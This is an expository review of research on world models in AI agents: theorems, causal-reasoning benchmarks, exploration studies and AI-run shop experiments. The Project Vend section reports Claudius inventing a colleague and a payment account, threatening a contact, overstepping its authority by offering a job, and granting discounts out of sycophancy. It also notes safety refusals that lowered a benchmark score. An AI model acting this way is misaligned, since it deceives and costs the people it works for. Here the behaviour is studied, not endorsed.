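These are upper limits, and the real error can be much smaller. In the supplier example, the formula allows an error of 0.15, but the estimate was exact. Depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent that achieves goals of depth 901 at 10% of the best possible rate has the same error limit as one that achieves goals of depth 101 at 90% of the best possible rate.

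The guarantee is weak for rare events. When P is 0.01, the error limit at depth 101 exceeds P, so the recovered model may omit the event. Suppose one delivery in a hundred arrives spoiled. The chance of no spoiled delivery in 50 is about 61%, so an agent that knows the true spoilage rate bets on none, as does an agent that believes spoiled deliveries never happen. Their bets first differ at 69 deliveries, when at least one spoiled delivery becomes more likely than none. This omission could be expensive for a shop, because δ measures lost chances of success, not lost money.

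Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing in this test, but the procedure worked well on average. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from that experience, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model known to be there, not whether an agent built without one would acquire it.

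### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful limit for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that this is unavoidable for a myopic agent, one whose goals concern only the next state. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no limit on any transition probability. Suppose it wants to sell out of bread today. It only needs to know which action is better, so it will hold a half-price sale whether that raises the chance of selling out from 50% to 90% or from 10% to 20%.

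An agent that reliably maximizes today's units sold has therefore shown only that it can rank actions by their immediate effect. Its success is no evidence that it knows how a half-price sale affects next week's cash. It may still know this, because the theorem identifies only what an agent must have learned to succeed.

The result also suggests a problem with training on immediate metrics. If a reward depends only on the next step, an agent can earn the maximum without learning what happens later. The onion training in SMB Bench was close to this case, because it scored each morning's order separately. A language model starts with knowledge from its training text, but such a reward does little to reinforce the use of that knowledge.

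### Which causal knowledge an agent needs

An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle many goals in a fixed world than to handle many changes to the world. Richens and colleagues explain this with two variables that change together within a single time step. In a shop, these might be the customer rating and the number of customers. A good rating may attract customers, or a busy shop may attract good ratings. An agent that can predict tomorrow's rating and customer count for every action can plan for any goal involving them, whichever explanation is right. But if the review site stops showing ratings, the agent needs to know which variable causes the other.

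Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that success at such goals can reveal the effects of interventions but generally not counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case under a different action. Suppose 70% of cafés would stay with a supplier after a full delivery and 50% would stay after a half delivery. One café received a half delivery and left. The probability that it would have stayed after a full delivery could be anything from 40% to 100%. It depends on how many of the cafés that would leave after a full delivery would also leave after a half delivery, and even perfect knowledge of both actions' effects doesn't determine that number.

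### Random choices and hidden state

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never chooses at random and does reasonably well on every goal. Language models usually sample their outputs at random, and every agent fails badly at something. Nayebi therefore assumes only that regret is low on average over a set of either-or bets. If the better side of a bet wins 80% of the time, an agent that picks the wrong side with probability w has a regret of 0.75w, as a share of the best possible success rate. A regret of 3% then means picking the wrong side 4% of the time. When a bet is close to a coin flip, low regret is almost no evidence that the agent knows the better side, because both sides win about equally often.

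*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows the agent to choose randomly, as long as δ is below one half. This method needs that limit because an agent that tosses a coin achieves at least half the best possible rate on these either-or goals without knowing anything. The paper also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomize. For example, the observer can ask the agent to choose between one punctual delivery and five late ones in a row.

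Cifuentes extends the result to worlds with hidden state. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it did. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, Cifuentes notes, an optimal agent may not need to know the hidden world at all.

Nayebi's bets are about observations, so they are a better guide to a real shop. One such bet is that the café will reorder within a week if the shop apologizes. An agent with low average regret must usually choose the right side when the odds clearly favor one side. But even perfect choices do not reveal the probabilities, because the right bet is the same whether the café will reorder with probability 60% or 90%. An observer can find the probability by offering the agent a choice between this bet and a lottery with known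 odds, then varying the lottery's odds. The point where the agent switches to the lottery reveals the probability.

### What the agent must remember

When some of the state is hidden, the agent's memory must distinguish situations that look the same but call for different actions. Nayebi proves a version of this for bets, and Yamin and colleagues prove one for agents that move between worlds with different hidden rules. If two histories leave the agent with the same memory, it behaves the same way after both, so when they call for opposite actions, it must often be wrong after at least one of them.

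Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether it should reach the upper or the lower end. In one version of the world, the up and down controls work in reverse, and the agent can discover this only by trying them. A policy that always commits to one branch succeeds half the time. Average results over eight training runs were:

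| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Sees the last three steps | 88% |
| Recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step | 75% to 78% |
| No memory, but told which version it is in | 100% |

The agent without memory did worse than committing blindly because it often dithered at the fork until time ran out. Yamin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the version from each agent's internal state. When the agents first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. On later visits, it was 97% to 100% accurate for the agents with memory and still at chance for the one without. The recurrent networks fell short despite having memory, probably more because of difficulties in training than missing information, since a recurrent network that was told the version still succeeded only 78% of the time.

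A language-model agent whose conversation restarts every morning remembers only what it can reread. Two cafés may have placed identical orders this week, although only one received only half its delivery in May. If the two need different treatment and neither the notes nor the sales records distinguish them, the agent will handle at least one badly, however well it understands cafés in general.

### Competence in pieces

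In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that no realistic agent is competent enough to satisfy a guarantee that covers every goal. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses actions based only on the current state and goal, for any δ below 1 there is some goal on which it misses the required success rate. For example, suppose an agent's chance of success at one step is 99% of the best possible. If a goal requires that step 11 times, the agent's overall chance of success is more than 10% below the best possible, since 0.99¹¹ is about 0.895.

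This shows that a single weakness can invalidate a guarantee that covers everything, even if the weakness is irrelevant to the tasks that matter. It does not refute the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires competence only up to a chosen depth and whose proof uses only a small set of goals.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time. Their algorithm offers the agent bets that depend only on, say, the supplier's punctuality. If the transition passes, its probability can be estimated from the agent's choices, with a limit on the error that shrinks faster with depth than the earlier limit. But part of the new limit does not shrink, so with δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, an error of about 0.03 remains possible at any depth. They also prove that any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ from the real world on transitions outside the certified set.

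The certification is also harder to apply outside a simulator, because the algorithm takes the true probability as one of its inputs. A simulator's designers can look that probability up, but in a real shop somebody would already have to know how often the supplier delivers on time in order to certify that the agent knows it. Unless the agent is competent or there is an independent check, its choices show at most what it acts as if it believes.

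### What follows for language-model agents

All these theorems assume a competent agent, so they imply nothing about an agent that isn't competent. Most of the language models tested in SMB Bench earned less than a simple buying rule. This does not show that they lack a causal model, and they may have learned part of one.

A good score on one benchmark is not enough for the theorems to apply either. They require success across many goals or many changes, while most simulated shops have only one goal, to make money. A fixed buying rule can do fairly well at that without any model, but it would fail if the owner asked it to run down all stock by Friday or to prepare for a supplier's strike. Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents cannot be built without world models. This does not contradict Brooks's example of Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans without a map, because Herbert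 was not a general agent.

Real businesses also break some of the mathematical assumptions. A bankrupt shop can't trade its way back to solvency, so not every state is reachable from every other. Customer satisfaction is hidden, and suppliers change their habits. The error limits above therefore do not carry over directly to a shop, although a world model is no less useful there.

Even where the theorems apply, they show only that the agent's policy encodes a world model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their result does not show that the agent plans with this model, and an observer may need thousands of carefully chosen questions to extract it. A language model could contain the right information about late deliveries and still not use it when writing a purchase order, which is one form of the knowing-doing gap.

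When an agent fails, the cause could be a wrong probability, a planning mistake, a missing note or a goal different from the owner's. The either-or method could help to tell these apart. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent chooses nearly optimally according to its own model, the method recovers that model, whether or not it is correct. The method works only if the agent acts consistently on its beliefs, which an agent with a knowing-doing gap does not do. If an agent is consistent enough, testers could offer it bets on late deliveries or lost customers and compare the recovered probabilities with those in the simulator.

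## Testing whether models predict the effects of actions

Inferring a model's beliefs from its bets takes many carefully designed questions. Most researchers instead ask the model what an action would cause and check its answer. They need to know the true answer to do this, so they usually work with invented causal systems or with simulators that they can rerun.

### Written tests of causal reasoning

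The earliest tests used questions about everyday causes, which a model can answer from memory. In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues suggested that language models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts from their training text. Such a model might correctly state that higher prices reduce sales but fail to calculate the size of an effect from unfamiliar figures.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues built CLadder in the same year to test whether models can calculate answers rather than recall them. They generated its yes-or-no questions from formal causal models. In a typical question, the model is told which variables influence which, along with some probabilities, and must say whether an action would make an outcome more likely. Guessing scores about 50%. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the original results as 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4.

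Newer models score far higher. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. At a medium reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5%. But they also found that the wording and numbers often reveal the answer. A model can answer many questions about the effect of an action by checking which of the first two probabilities is larger. In another type of question, the correct answer to "does X affect Y" is always no. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, scored 87% using features such as the question's length and its first two probabilities.

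Clarke and colleagues suspect that newer models learned these shortcuts from published CLadder questions. When they deleted the background conditions and the causal diagram, five leading models lost at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to almost 0%.

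A high CLadder score is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning, but this does not show that the models cannot reason. A model can sometimes guess a missing diagram from the story, as a person would. On CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, every GPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 50%, with or without reasoning, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. These results are harder to interpret because such uniform failure might come from the one-word answer format or from the questions themselves.

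In Corr2Cause, another test by Jin and colleagues, a model is told which variables are correlated and must judge which causal claims follow. According to *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), models trained on its questions did well until details such as the variables' names were changed. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), GLM-5.1 later reached an F1 score of 93.2, which combines the share of its positive answers that were right with the share of true cases it found. An external program did the probabilistic updating, so the score measures the model and program together.

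### Good directions from an incoherent map

The Manhattan route model that Quanta Magazine described comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained neural networks from scratch to predict the next turn in taxi routes. A network trained on shortest routes almost always chose a legal turn, and 97% of the routes it produced were the shortest possible.

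Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why legal next steps are weak evidence of a world model. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested longer continuations in two ways. In the compression test, they took two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, and checked whether the network allowed the same onward routes from both. In the distinction test, they took routes to different places and checked whether the network found the onward routes that are possible from only one of them. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

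| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with altered street lengths | 100% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

A detour is a small intervention because it puts the car somewhere the network would not have sent it. The networks trained on shortest paths had seen only the choices of sensible drivers, much as an agent given a previous manager's records has seen only that manager's choices. Random walks include turns no sensible driver would make. They also supplied the most data, with 91 million routes, but quantity is probably not the whole explanation, because the network trained on 31 million altered shortest paths did worse on detours than the one trained on 2.9 million exact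 ones.

Large language models showed a similar pattern on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But it scored only 21% on compression, which tests whether a model judges further clues the same way after two sets of clues that leave the same seatings possible.

These tests need a world with a known list of states and rules. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa's group instead proposed examining how a model learns something new. They repeatedly fit the model to small synthetic datasets that obey a known set of rules, then see how it extrapolates. For instance, a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics from planetary orbits should extrapolate in ways consistent with Newton's laws.

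### Rerunning history with one change

Li and colleagues test effects of actions more directly in CivWorldBench, which uses the open-source strategy game Freeciv. Between 3 and 10 computer-controlled civilizations expand, trade, do research and fight for 400 to 1,200 turns. The benchmark has 475 such worlds and stops each at about four points, 1,900 in all. The language model does not play. It reads text reports from three moments in the game, with a summary of events between them, and answers questions at three levels:

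- **Forecasting.** The model predicts eleven quantities, such as treasury, population and military units, 60 to 300 turns ahead. It also gives probabilities for events such as the capture of a city.
- **Hidden state.** It ranks the civilizations by aggression, expansion, trade and preference for building, and infers how common disasters are and how fast cities and research grow.
- **Intervention.** It reads about an edit to the game, such as extra gold, a destroyed city or a more aggressive ruler, and forecasts again.

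Several personality traits had little or no effect in the original game, so Li and colleagues changed its code so that they affected behaviour. Without this change, the model could not have inferred the traits from behaviour.

To find the true effect of an edit, the researchers load a saved game and run it once with the edit and once without. They also run a placebo, an edit of the same kind that should have little effect. For example, the real edit might add 90 points to a ruler's aggression, and the placebo 3.

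Their main measure of accuracy is called capture. Let d be the true effect on one quantity, and d̂ the predicted effect, which is the model's median forecast with the edit minus its median forecast without it. For each kind of edit,

capture = 1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|,

summing over the quantities that really changed. Perfect predictions score 1. A model that always predicts no effect has d̂ = 0 everywhere, so the two sums are equal and it scores 0. A negative score means that the model would have done better to ignore the edit. Li and colleagues cut off scores below −1 and average over the eleven kinds of edit.

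A model can predict the direction of every effect correctly and still have negative capture. Suppose an edit's true effects on three quantities, in comparable units, are +4, −2 and +2, and a model predicts +9, −5 and +3. The sizes of its errors add up to 9 and those of the true effects to 8, so its capture is 1 − 9/8, or about −0.13. A prediction in the right direction is worse than predicting no effect if it is more than twice the true effect. In the benchmark's main setting, where the reports cover all civilizations, 17% to 35% of the models' right-direction predictions were that large.

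The table shows five of the eleven models in that setting. Forecast skill is 0 for extending the recent trend and 1 for a perfect forecast. Guessing gets 50% on trait ranking and direction. The last column shows the average size of each model's forecast changes after a real edit and after a placebo.

| | Forecast skill | Trait ranking | Direction of effect | Capture | Change after real edit / placebo |
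|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 50% | 57% | −0.25 | 0.13 / 0.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 50% | 61% | −0.35 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 54% | 65% | −0.08 | 0.07 / 0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 56% | 63% | −0.60 | 0.17 / 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.21 | 52% | 64% | −0.61 | 0.38 / 0.30 |
| Assisted expert | 0.37 | 56% | 76% | +0.13 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Ten of the eleven models beat chance on direction. The exception, Nemotron 3 Ultra, left many answers missing or unreadable, which count as wrong. All eleven had negative capture. Claude Opus 5 had the only positive capture score of any unassisted model in any setting, +0.01, when the reports showed the world from one civilization's point of view.

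The assisted expert is a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a manual on the game's rules, regularities drawn from 447 other worlds, working notes and Python for calculations. Even a perfect predictor could not score 1, because an edited game can diverge from the unedited one by chance. Li and colleagues estimate the practical ceiling at about +0.39. But chance does not explain the negative scores, because predicting no effect would have earned 0.

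Most models also changed their forecasts almost as much after a placebo edit, which should not affect the outcome, as after an edit that should. Li and colleagues interpret this as over-reaction, but some of the change could come from inconsistency. Each predicted effect is the difference between two separate answers, so random variation between them looks like an effect. The expert worked through its questions in sequence to keep its forecasts consistent. Among 176 outcomes that actually changed, it predicted exactly no change for 59, compared with 35 for Claude Opus 5 and 16 for unassisted GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its advantage in capture may therefore come from predicting no change more often, although it also predicted the direction of changes better.

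*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) applies similar methods to a city-building game, a disease model and Freeciv, with interventions such as a vaccination campaign. It replays each world many times with different random seeds, so the answer depends less on chance in a single run.

### Why good forecasters misjudge effects

GLM-5.3 and the assisted expert had the same forecast skill, but the expert's capture was positive and GLM-5.3's was −0.25. One possible reason is that many forecasts need no causal knowledge. A civilization that has grown steadily for 80 turns will probably keep growing, and a model can predict that from the trend alone. When an edit breaks the pattern, the model has to identify which parts still hold.

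A model that relies on correlations will also tend to get the size of an effect wrong, like the shop that overestimated the effect of reviews on profit. If rich civilizations usually have many cities, mainly because good land produces both wealth and cities, such a model will predict too many new cities from a gift of gold.

Effects are also small compared with the quantities they change. If a civilization will have 1,000 gold, a forecast within 50 is very good. But if an edit adds only 20 gold, and the forecasts with and without the edit are each off by 50 in opposite directions, the estimated effect is off by 100, five times its true size. A forecaster can avoid this by making one forecast and adjusting it for the edit, so that both forecasts share the same error and it cancels when they are subtracted.

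Li and colleagues also tried supplying the missing causal knowledge by giving three models a short note on how the game handles each kind of edit. In the main setting, capture rose by about 0.10 for Qwen3.8-27B but fell by about 0.10 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and 0.07 for Gemma 4 31B, and all three remained below zero. With only about 50 outcomes per model, these changes could easily be noise, but they don't suggest that a brief explanation of the rules is enough. Their separate experiments, in which models wrote simulators or advised a player, suggest that forecasting skill alone is a poor predictor of usefulness.

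### Finding causes by experiment

Researchers choose the interventions in CivWorldBench, but a shop agent can choose its own, such as raising one price for a week. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the ability to choose interventions in an imaginary laboratory where the properties of crystals affect one another and determine a resonance frequency. The causal diagram and equations are new in every episode, so the agent cannot recall them.

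In the standard version, the agent starts with two records of earlier measurements. It then changes properties of one crystal and observes the results. It can make 12 such interventions when there are four variables and 20 when there are six. Finally, it predicts the frequency of a second crystal from that crystal's other properties. At every step it also writes its current causal diagram and equation for the frequency, so the researchers can score the explanation separately from the prediction.

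The two scores can differ widely. On six-variable problems, when GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort only observed records, it predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of episodes, but its causal diagrams had an F1 score of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it combined observation with its own interventions, its accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 score rose to 0.80.

A small invented case shows how a right prediction can go with a wrong diagram. Suppose

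frequency = 10 + 2 × temperature + 3 × conductivity,

and each extra degree also raises conductivity by 1. An agent that has learned only this equation can predict the frequency of any crystal whose temperature and conductivity it can read. But if someone asks what one degree of heating will do, it will say that the frequency rises by 2. The true answer is 5, because the heating also raises conductivity.

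Yang and colleagues also gave the smaller GPT-5-mini a ready-made series of informative interventions. On four-variable problems, its predictions improved from 48% to 90% correct, but its diagrams got worse. They conclude that giving an agent good experimental data cannot replace having it choose experiments, at least for recovering the diagram. The agent seems to have used the extra data mainly to fit the frequency equation, which was enough to make the predictions.

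Agents typically left about half their interventions unused, even in successful runs, so stopping early does not by itself explain failure. Failed agents differed more clearly in their final explanations, which contradicted measurements they had already made, whereas successful agents' explanations mostly fitted their data. When the researchers added one step in which GPT-5-mini checked its explanation against its data before answering, its accuracy on four-variable problems rose from 48% to 60%.

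CausaLab's interventions are milder than Pearl's do-operation because they shift a property's base value but let its other causes continue to affect it. For example, a shop might raise the list price of bread while still applying an automatic evening discount. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) also has agents run experiments on hidden causal systems. It removes names that could hint at the answer and distinguishes failures of experimental design, statistical power and causal inference.

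### Knowing when the data cannot answer

An agent often has only records and cannot experiment. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) contains 953 scenes, each with a story, a data table and questions from all three of Pearl's levels. The agent writes code to analyse the data. For some questions, the story and data do not determine the answer, however large the table, so the correct response is to abstain.

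In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both the decision to irrigate and the amount of erosion, but nobody has measured it. The subsidy is an instrument, something that affects the outcome (erosion) only by changing the treatment (irrigation). Without further assumptions, an instrument does not determine irrigation's average effect across all farms. The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data were enough to answer a question when they were not, usually because an instrument was present.

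Leban and colleagues gave twelve models a 100-task exam modelled on real datasets and a 200-task exam with harder causal structures and noisier measurements. Each model took both exams three times. The table gives results for five models. The first two columns show the share of right-or-wrong tasks that each model passed, including decisions to abstain. The last column shows the typical error in numerical answers, relative to the size of the quantity.

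| | Passed, realistic exam | Passed, hard exam | Median numerical error, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% | 0.155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% | 84% | 0.140 |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 73% | 0.121 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 69% | 0.437 |

Safety refusals lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam, and the researchers kept scenes that triggered them out of the hard one.

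All twelve models recovered the causal diagram from the story almost perfectly, but they differed in how well they judged which conclusions it supported. Some answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra was the best at these judgments, but GLM 5.3 came first overall on the hard exam because its numerical answers were better.

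Every model was overconfident. When asked for ranges that should contain the true effect 95% of the time, they all gave ranges that missed it more than 5% of the time. In about three quarters of the misses, the range was centred in the right place but too narrow. A shop relying on such a range could be right about the average effect of a price cut but keep too little cash for a bad week.

### Choosing what to try next

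An agent with a limited budget must divide it between exploration (trying unfamiliar options) and exploitation (using what it already knows). A low score can result from poor exploration or poor exploitation. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the two by calculating the best result the agent could have achieved with the information it found.

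Suppose the best supplier would earn a shop $100 a day. The agent has tried only two others, which earn $60 and $80 a day, and keeps buying from the $60 one. It loses $20 a day because it never found the best supplier, and another $20 because it isn't using the better of the two it tried. In the paper's experiments, models with stronger language and reasoning abilities tended to explore better.

In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models did worse than simple hand-written strategies on every task and at every budget. In one task, the agent queries points on an unknown landscape to find its highest peak. The researchers looked closely at Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, and found that it often settled on a lower peak early and used the rest of its budget on nearby points.

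Testing an option again is sometimes right, because a good first result may have been luck. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulates a laboratory search for the best candidate, in which every measurement is noisy. Three of the five models tested spent most of their budget on re-testing. On an artificial landscape, another model made the opposite mistake and trusted single readings, and all five chose a worse final candidate than a basic scripted strategy did.

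The models that re-tested too much had run short of new candidates worth trying. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, the models re-tested less, and two of them chose much better candidates on real protein data. The excessive re-testing therefore seems to have happened partly because the models lacked new candidates, which a harness can supply.

Training can also reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in three text environments without a task and measured what share of a set of checkpoints they reached. Reinforcement learning for task completion cut that share from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B, another small model. An agent trained only to finish familiar tasks may be less likely to discover how an unfamiliar shop works.

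### Newer models and higher effort

Some of these results may understate what models can do now. The strongest model in CausaLab was GPT-5.2, which several later versions have replaced. In CausalDS, GPT-6 Astra passed 90% of the hard exam's right-or-wrong tasks, 21 percentage points more than GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 60 of CivWorldBench's decision points, where it scored 36.6 out of 100 on an overall index, compared with 29.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 51.2 for the assisted expert. The index combines all three levels, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from predicting effects.

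Reasoning effort also affects scores. A medium setting raised GPT-5.5's CLadder score from 81% to 95%, although shortcuts in the questions make that gain hard to interpret. In CivWorldBench, turning off reasoning reduced Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's forecast skill from 0.27 to 0.22. To limit the cost, Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort and on only a tenth of the decision points. Higher effort might have improved their predictions of effects.

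It is less clear how well the results carry over to real businesses. CausaLab's systems have three to seven variables and mostly linear equations, and all of CivWorldBench's worlds come from one game with built-in computer players. Across ten models, CivWorldBench's overall index has a correlation of 0.73 with performance in real forecasting contests. But those contests score forecasts against what happened, and nobody can rerun those events without a particular decision, so the contests cannot confirm the benchmark's scores for predicting the effects of actions.

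## Running a shop: lapses of common sense and lost track of events

Tests like CivWorldBench score one prediction at a time. An agent that runs a shop for months must also remember what it has ordered, promised and charged, and use ordinary business sense while customers ask for favours. The best-known attempt at this is Project Vend, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran in 2025 with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm.

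### An office shop that lost money

The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. It could search the web, e-mail wholesalers, change prices and chat with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves when Claudius asked, and also acted as the wholesaler without telling it. The shop's full history would not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so Claudius kept notes on balances and expected cash flow.

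Claudius did some things well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, started taking pre-orders when an employee suggested it, and refused orders for sensitive items. But the shop lost money. Its steepest loss began when an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others wanted one too. Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it had quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost.

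It made other mistakes:

- A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.
- It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that offered the same drink free, and carried on after a customer pointed this out.
- It handed out discount codes to employees who asked, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.
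- For a while, it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. One of them questioned this, since employees were 99% of its customers. On those figures, the offer cut the average price by almost a quarter, which wipes out the profit on anything marked up by a third. Claudius called the objection "an excellent point" and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

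On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, but no such person existed. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after its notes recorded an invented meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

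### What Claudius knew

Several times, customers told Claudius a fact it seemed to be missing. If ignorance had caused the lapse, its behaviour should have changed afterwards.

| Lapse | Did Claudius have the knowledge? | Would a habit of pleasing customers explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes sold below cost | Not the cost, but it could have looked it up | Partly |
| Irn-Bru offer ignored | It knew the offer and could have looked up the cost | No |
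| Coke Zero at $3 | Yes, a customer told it | No |
| Discounts and free items | Yes, it agreed that the staff discount made little sense | Yes |
| Invented account and invented colleague | No, it held false beliefs | No |

Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. This explains the discounts and gifts well, and Anthropic also attributes the cube prices to eagerness to satisfy customers. It does not explain the Irn-Bru, because agreeing would have pleased the customer and earned up to $85, or the Coke Zero, because customers would hardly have minded a lower price. In both cases, Claudius seems to have treated a business opportunity or problem as a message to answer politely, without deciding anything about stock or prices.

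Claudius may have resumed the discounts because it forgot its plan, or because it remembered the plan but gave in to the next request. Forgetting is plausible because Anthropic reports serious problems with learning and memory. Claudius's notes from those days could help settle this, since forgetting is unlikely if they contained the plan and Claudius read them.

To avoid asking customers to pay into an invented account, Claudius needed to check the account details against a reliable record. Better business sense would not have prevented the error, because asking customers to pay into the shop's account is sensible.

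### Records, required checks and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic did not train either model for shopkeeping. It gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

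Anthropic counts required procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting. Prices generally rose and waits grew longer, but both became more realistic. This suggests that Claudius had lost money on tungsten cubes because it failed to look up a fact that was easy to find. Anthropic also credits better prompts with reducing unwise discounts, and thinks it helped to give custom merchandise to a separate agent called Clothius. Clothius made a profit on some tungsten cubes, and doing so became easier after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them.

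The least successful addition was a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets for Claudius and had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up an item's full price instead of part of it, so the number of discounts was a poor measure of how much money the shop was giving away. Anthropic writes that the business may have become profitable in spite of its manager. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, and the two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

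Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same months, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The shop's customers, who were employees, also grew tired of pressing for discounts.

Claudius remained easy to mislead. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and the other agent, Cash, both agreed. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the deal. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It backed off when somebody told it that it had no authority to hire. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee claimed without evidence to speak for a whole department, and Claudius then announced that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive.

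Claudius and Cash changed course on the onion contract and the job offer once somebody told them the relevant fact. By the simple test for ignorance, those mistakes came from not knowing, unlike the ones with the Coke Zero and the discounts. But the corrections depended on a bystander who knew the law and happened to be reading the conversation.

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to exploit the system. According to Futurism, the agents began with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

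### The delivery that had not arrived

Researchers can rerun a simulated shop, but they cannot rerun a real office shop with the same customers. *Vending-Bench*, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, before Project Vend, simulates a vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 for a machine with 12 slots. It orders from suppliers by e-mail, and another language model writes their replies. A sub-agent fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Sales depend on price, weather, season, day of the week and the variety of products. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

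Andon Labs ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an average net worth of $2,218 and o3-mini reached $907. One person, who played for five hours without preparation, reached $844. Sonnet's results varied widely between runs, and in at least one it sold nothing. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human, 473 against 344, but finished with only $582 because its prices were too low.

Runs usually went wrong in the same way:

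1. A supplier confirms an order by e-mail and gives an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes that the goods have arrived, although they may come later in the day.
3. It tells the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent reports an error because the goods are not there.
4. The agent concludes that something has gone badly wrong and starts trying to fix a problem that does not exist.

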